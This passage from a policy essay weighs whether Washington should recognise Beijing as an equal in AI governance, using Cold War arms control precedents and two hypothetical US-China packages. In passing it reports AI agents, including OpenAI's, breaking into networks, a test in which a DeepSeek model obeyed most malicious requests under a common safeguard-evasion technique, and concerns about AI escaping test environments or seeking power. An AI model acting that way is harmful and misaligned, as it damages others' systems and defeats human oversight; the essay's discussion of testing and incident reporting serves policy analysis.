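Larson and Shevchenko offer the most developed argument for recognition. In 2010 they advised Washington to hold summits and dialogues with China, give it leadership roles in exchange for greater responsibility, and avoid actions that damage its prestige. They thought Beijing was more likely to raise the value of its currency out of self-interest than in response to humiliating demands from Congress. The same reasoning would favour presenting AI testing as something both countries need rather than as an American standard China must meet.

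Their evidence is suggestive, but it shows recognition rewarding cooperation more clearly than causing it. After the attacks of September 2001, China supported American counterterrorism and sponsored talks on North Korea's nuclear programme, and President Bush responded with formal summits and strategic dialogues. By their account, much of the Chinese cooperation came before that recognition. China was also far weaker then, so in 2026 it may see the kind of dialogue that flattered it in the Bush years as simply its due.

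The space race is a closer technological precedent. Hatz cites the political scientist Joslyn Barnhart, who finds that prestige helped drive the US-Soviet competition in space and suggests that it may do the same in the US-Chinese competition over AI. If so, part of the AI race is about appearing to be first, and a government can share that prestige with a rival without giving it any technology. The United States and the Soviet Union did something like this at the Moscow summit of 1972, when they signed an agreement on space cooperation that led to an American and a Soviet spacecraft docking in orbit in 1975. But Americans had already walked on the Moon by then, and it is easier to share the honour after winning a race than while the result is still open.

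Refusing recognition also has drawbacks. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled nuclear technology. According to research that Hatz reviews, Moscow rejected it as an attempt to cement American dominance. The researchers conclude that rivals will not regard a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) similarly argues that Beijing will never accept an agreement on the pace of AI development that leaves it permanently in second place. But he wants Washington to be ready to threaten trade restrictions, rather than rely on courtesy, so that both countries have a reason to agree.

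Talks may also be useful even if China gives nothing in return. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) cites former American officials who say that discussions of AI safety give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. This is a good argument for dialogue but a weak one for declaring equality, since officials can learn from a rival without recognising it as an equal. Chinese officials would also learn from the Americans.

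Recognition might also strengthen Chinese officials who worry about losing control of AI, by giving them a visible success with Washington. Similarly, earlier concessions could have strengthened the Japanese moderates who were defending naval limits before 1934. This is speculation, because outsiders know little about those officials' standing in the Chinese government.

### Reasons not to

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants Washington to coordinate with Beijing and stay ahead of it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that companies should slow the growth of AI capabilities because AI now helps to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He proposes placing outside evaluators in every leading company, followed by coordination among democracies and then an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. The New Indian Express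 reports that his steps with China range from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, and that he cites SALT as a model for limiting the speed of self-improvement.

Amodei also wants democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible", as CBS News quotes him, so that they have room to slow down safely. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that this means restricting chips and chipmaking equipment, and stopping model theft and unauthorised distillation. His approach thus includes limits, as SALT did, but not the recognition of parity that accompanied them.

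The ABM Treaty partly supports him, since an American lead in missile defence helped bring Moscow to the table. But the treaty bound both countries equally, and the United States accepted severe limits on a technology in which it was ahead. The lead was useful in bargaining because Washington was willing to trade it. If Washington asks China to slow down without putting its own lead up for negotiation, Beijing has less reason to agree.

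Beijing's answer was hostile, with China's Foreign Ministry saying that "narratives of threat" only disrupted global AI governance. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment told CBS News that the Chinese government, like many American officials, rejects calls for a slowdown. She said Beijing sees such calls as an American effort to assert technological dominance. Lorenzo Falcucci, a policy adviser, wrote to a Singapore newspaper that it was unrealistic to call China authoritarian and a grave danger and then expect it to negotiate (Falcucci, in *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*). He suggests starting with the vulnerabilities the two countries share, as he thinks SALT did.

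Sinha criticises Amodei on different grounds, using a mathematical model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In the model, two countries race for AI, and their choices depend on the gap between them, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control and doubt about whether the prize exists. In some circumstances the leader pauses while the country behind sprints to catch up. The country behind stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful, but not when its chip supply is cut. If that is right, evidence about accidents would do more to slow China than export controls or recognition as an equal.

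Chinese officials seem to take such accidents more seriously than before. In 2024 a framework issued under China's internet regulator raised the possibility of future AI seeking power and competing with humans for control, and the 2025 version expanded on this concern. In November 2026, according to jacquesthibs, the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* warned that AI could threaten human survival. But the article did not call for slower development, and some readers took it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

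The National Institute for Public Policy rejects the bargain altogether. It argues that China, being behind, gains by slowing everyone else down while it speeds up, and compares this with Soviet conduct under nuclear arms control. On this view, recognising China as an equal would reward a trailing rival and give it a say in how fast the United States moves. The comparison is only partly fair, since the Soviet Union kept to the launcher limits while building more warheads, as the United States did. But the risk is real whenever China can accept a limit that restrains American laboratories and is hard to verify in Chinese ones.

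Recognising China as an equal could also undermine the export controls. Once a US president had called China a peer in setting the rules for AI, Beijing could ask why he still denied it chips. Washington could reply that it had recognised China's standing only in safety talks. The Soviet case suggests that this would not settle the matter for long, because Brezhnev treated equality in missiles as grounds for claiming equality in the Middle East. If Beijing wants chips more than status, it may also accept the recognition without changing its behaviour.

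Allies might object too. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports concern that other countries will have less influence over AI rules if Washington and Beijing set them. The Europeans voiced a similar fear in 1973, but the United States did not rely on them to make its missiles. Its position in chips does depend on companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. If their governments concluded that Washington was settling AI with Beijing without consulting them, they would have less reason to enforce export controls that cost their own companies sales, which could weaken the United States in AI.

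### Where the nuclear analogy breaks down

Critics of the analogy usually begin by pointing out that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of arms, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, oppose AI arms control outright, and the institute that published them calls it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that governments can count and cap. The papers collected in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) also find traditional arms control poorly suited to AI with human-level abilities, but propose new forms of governance, including a cartel that would separate military from civilian uses.

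Hatz accepts most of the differences but defends the comparison, arguing that researchers often use nuclear history to describe strategic problems precisely or to learn what will not work, and that neither use requires the two technologies to be alike. This defence fits the study of recognition well, because a government's wish for rank doesn't depend on whether the rivalry is over nuclear weapons or AI, and the mistakes of 1972 were mostly about language and expectations.

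The pace of change in AI is a more serious difficulty for a bargain over status. The Soviet Union took most of a decade to reach parity and then kept it until its collapse. In AI, a lead of several months can shrink or grow between two summits. A declaration of equality might be premature when the presidents signed it and out of date a year later. American critics would say that Washington had given up its higher status for nothing if China then fell behind, while Beijing might no longer settle for equality if China moved ahead.

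### Two packages compared

The following example is hypothetical. Neither government has proposed either package, and the consequences are inferences from the 1972 record and the evidence above.

In the first package, Trump and Xi sign a joint declaration that creates no duties. It states that the United States and China deal with each other as equals in setting rules for advanced AI and share responsibility for keeping it under human control.

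The second package contains the same statement of equality, but puts it into practice through a joint body with an American and a Chinese chair. The body meets only while both governments carry out two duties:

- Each tells the other within three days when it learns that an AI agent run from its territory has broken into systems in the other country.
- Each requires its developers to test their most capable models before release for a short list of dangers, such as escaping a test environment or helping to make biological weapons, and exchanges the methods and a summary of the results.

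| | Declaration alone | Equality tied to duties |
|---|---|---|
| The United States gains | Goodwill, and a text to cite in later disputes | Warnings, and some knowledge of how China tests its models |
| China gains | Public recognition, in full, on the day of signing | The same recognition over time, with warnings and American testing methods |
| Each can check | Almost nothing | Break-ins on its own networks, and tests on models it can obtain |
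| Each can withdraw | Its respect for the declaration, at the price of an open insult | Its reports, test results and attendance at meetings |

The declaration would probably repeat the history of the Basic Principles. Beijing could cite it against the next export control, and Washington against the next Chinese cyberattack. Each could accuse the other of breaking its word, and the text would not show which was right.

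Incident reports are easier to check because the victim also has evidence. Suppose AI agents run from China break into ten American networks in a year. American investigators discover eight of the break-ins and trace them to China, and Beijing reports six of those eight. Washington then knows that Beijing failed to report two, but not whether Chinese officials hid them or never knew of them. It does not know about the two break-ins its investigators missed, and it would not see an incident that stayed inside a Chinese laboratory. The check is partial, but neither country has to let inspectors in.

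The United States might have more incidents to report at first, given the break-ins by OpenAI's agents, and Trump has been reluctant to add guardrails. If Washington signed an agreement without requiring its companies to report such incidents, it would be the first to fall short of its commitments, and China would have a legitimate grievance.

Testing would be unequal in another way. American officials can download a Chinese open-weight model and repeat the tests, but Chinese officials cannot do this with a closed American model unless its maker gives them access. Anthropic cites an American government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. Washington could repeat such tests to see whether a Chinese developer had improved. But Anthropic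 also reports that Chinese developers are starting to keep their best models closed, which would make both governments rely more on each other's summaries.

Exchanging test methods is also risky. A study of nuclear safety cooperation that Hatz reviews found that sharing complex safety technology requires close technical work and considerable trust, because it can expose sensitive information. Similarly, a test for whether a model can break into a power grid may teach the other side something about how to do it. The first exchanges would therefore have to cover simpler matters, such as how to keep a model inside its test environment.

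The second package makes recognition conditional, which is its main advantage over the Basic Principles. A co-chaired joint body provides recognition at every meeting, so either government can suspend that recognition without withdrawing from a treaty. Suspending it would still be a public slight, and a president might hesitate to do so over two missing reports. It would help if the governments agreed in advance that officials would first raise missing reports in private, as the American and Soviet navies did with complaints under their 1972 agreement on incidents at sea.

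Beijing might prefer the declaration, since it would recognise China as an equal without imposing any duties. If China refused the second package, that would not prove it cared only about rank, because Chinese officials could also fear that the tests would expose secrets or serve as a pretext for new controls. But if Beijing accepted the reporting duty and asked for more chips instead of a second chair, Washington would learn that China wanted chips more than the status it had been offered.
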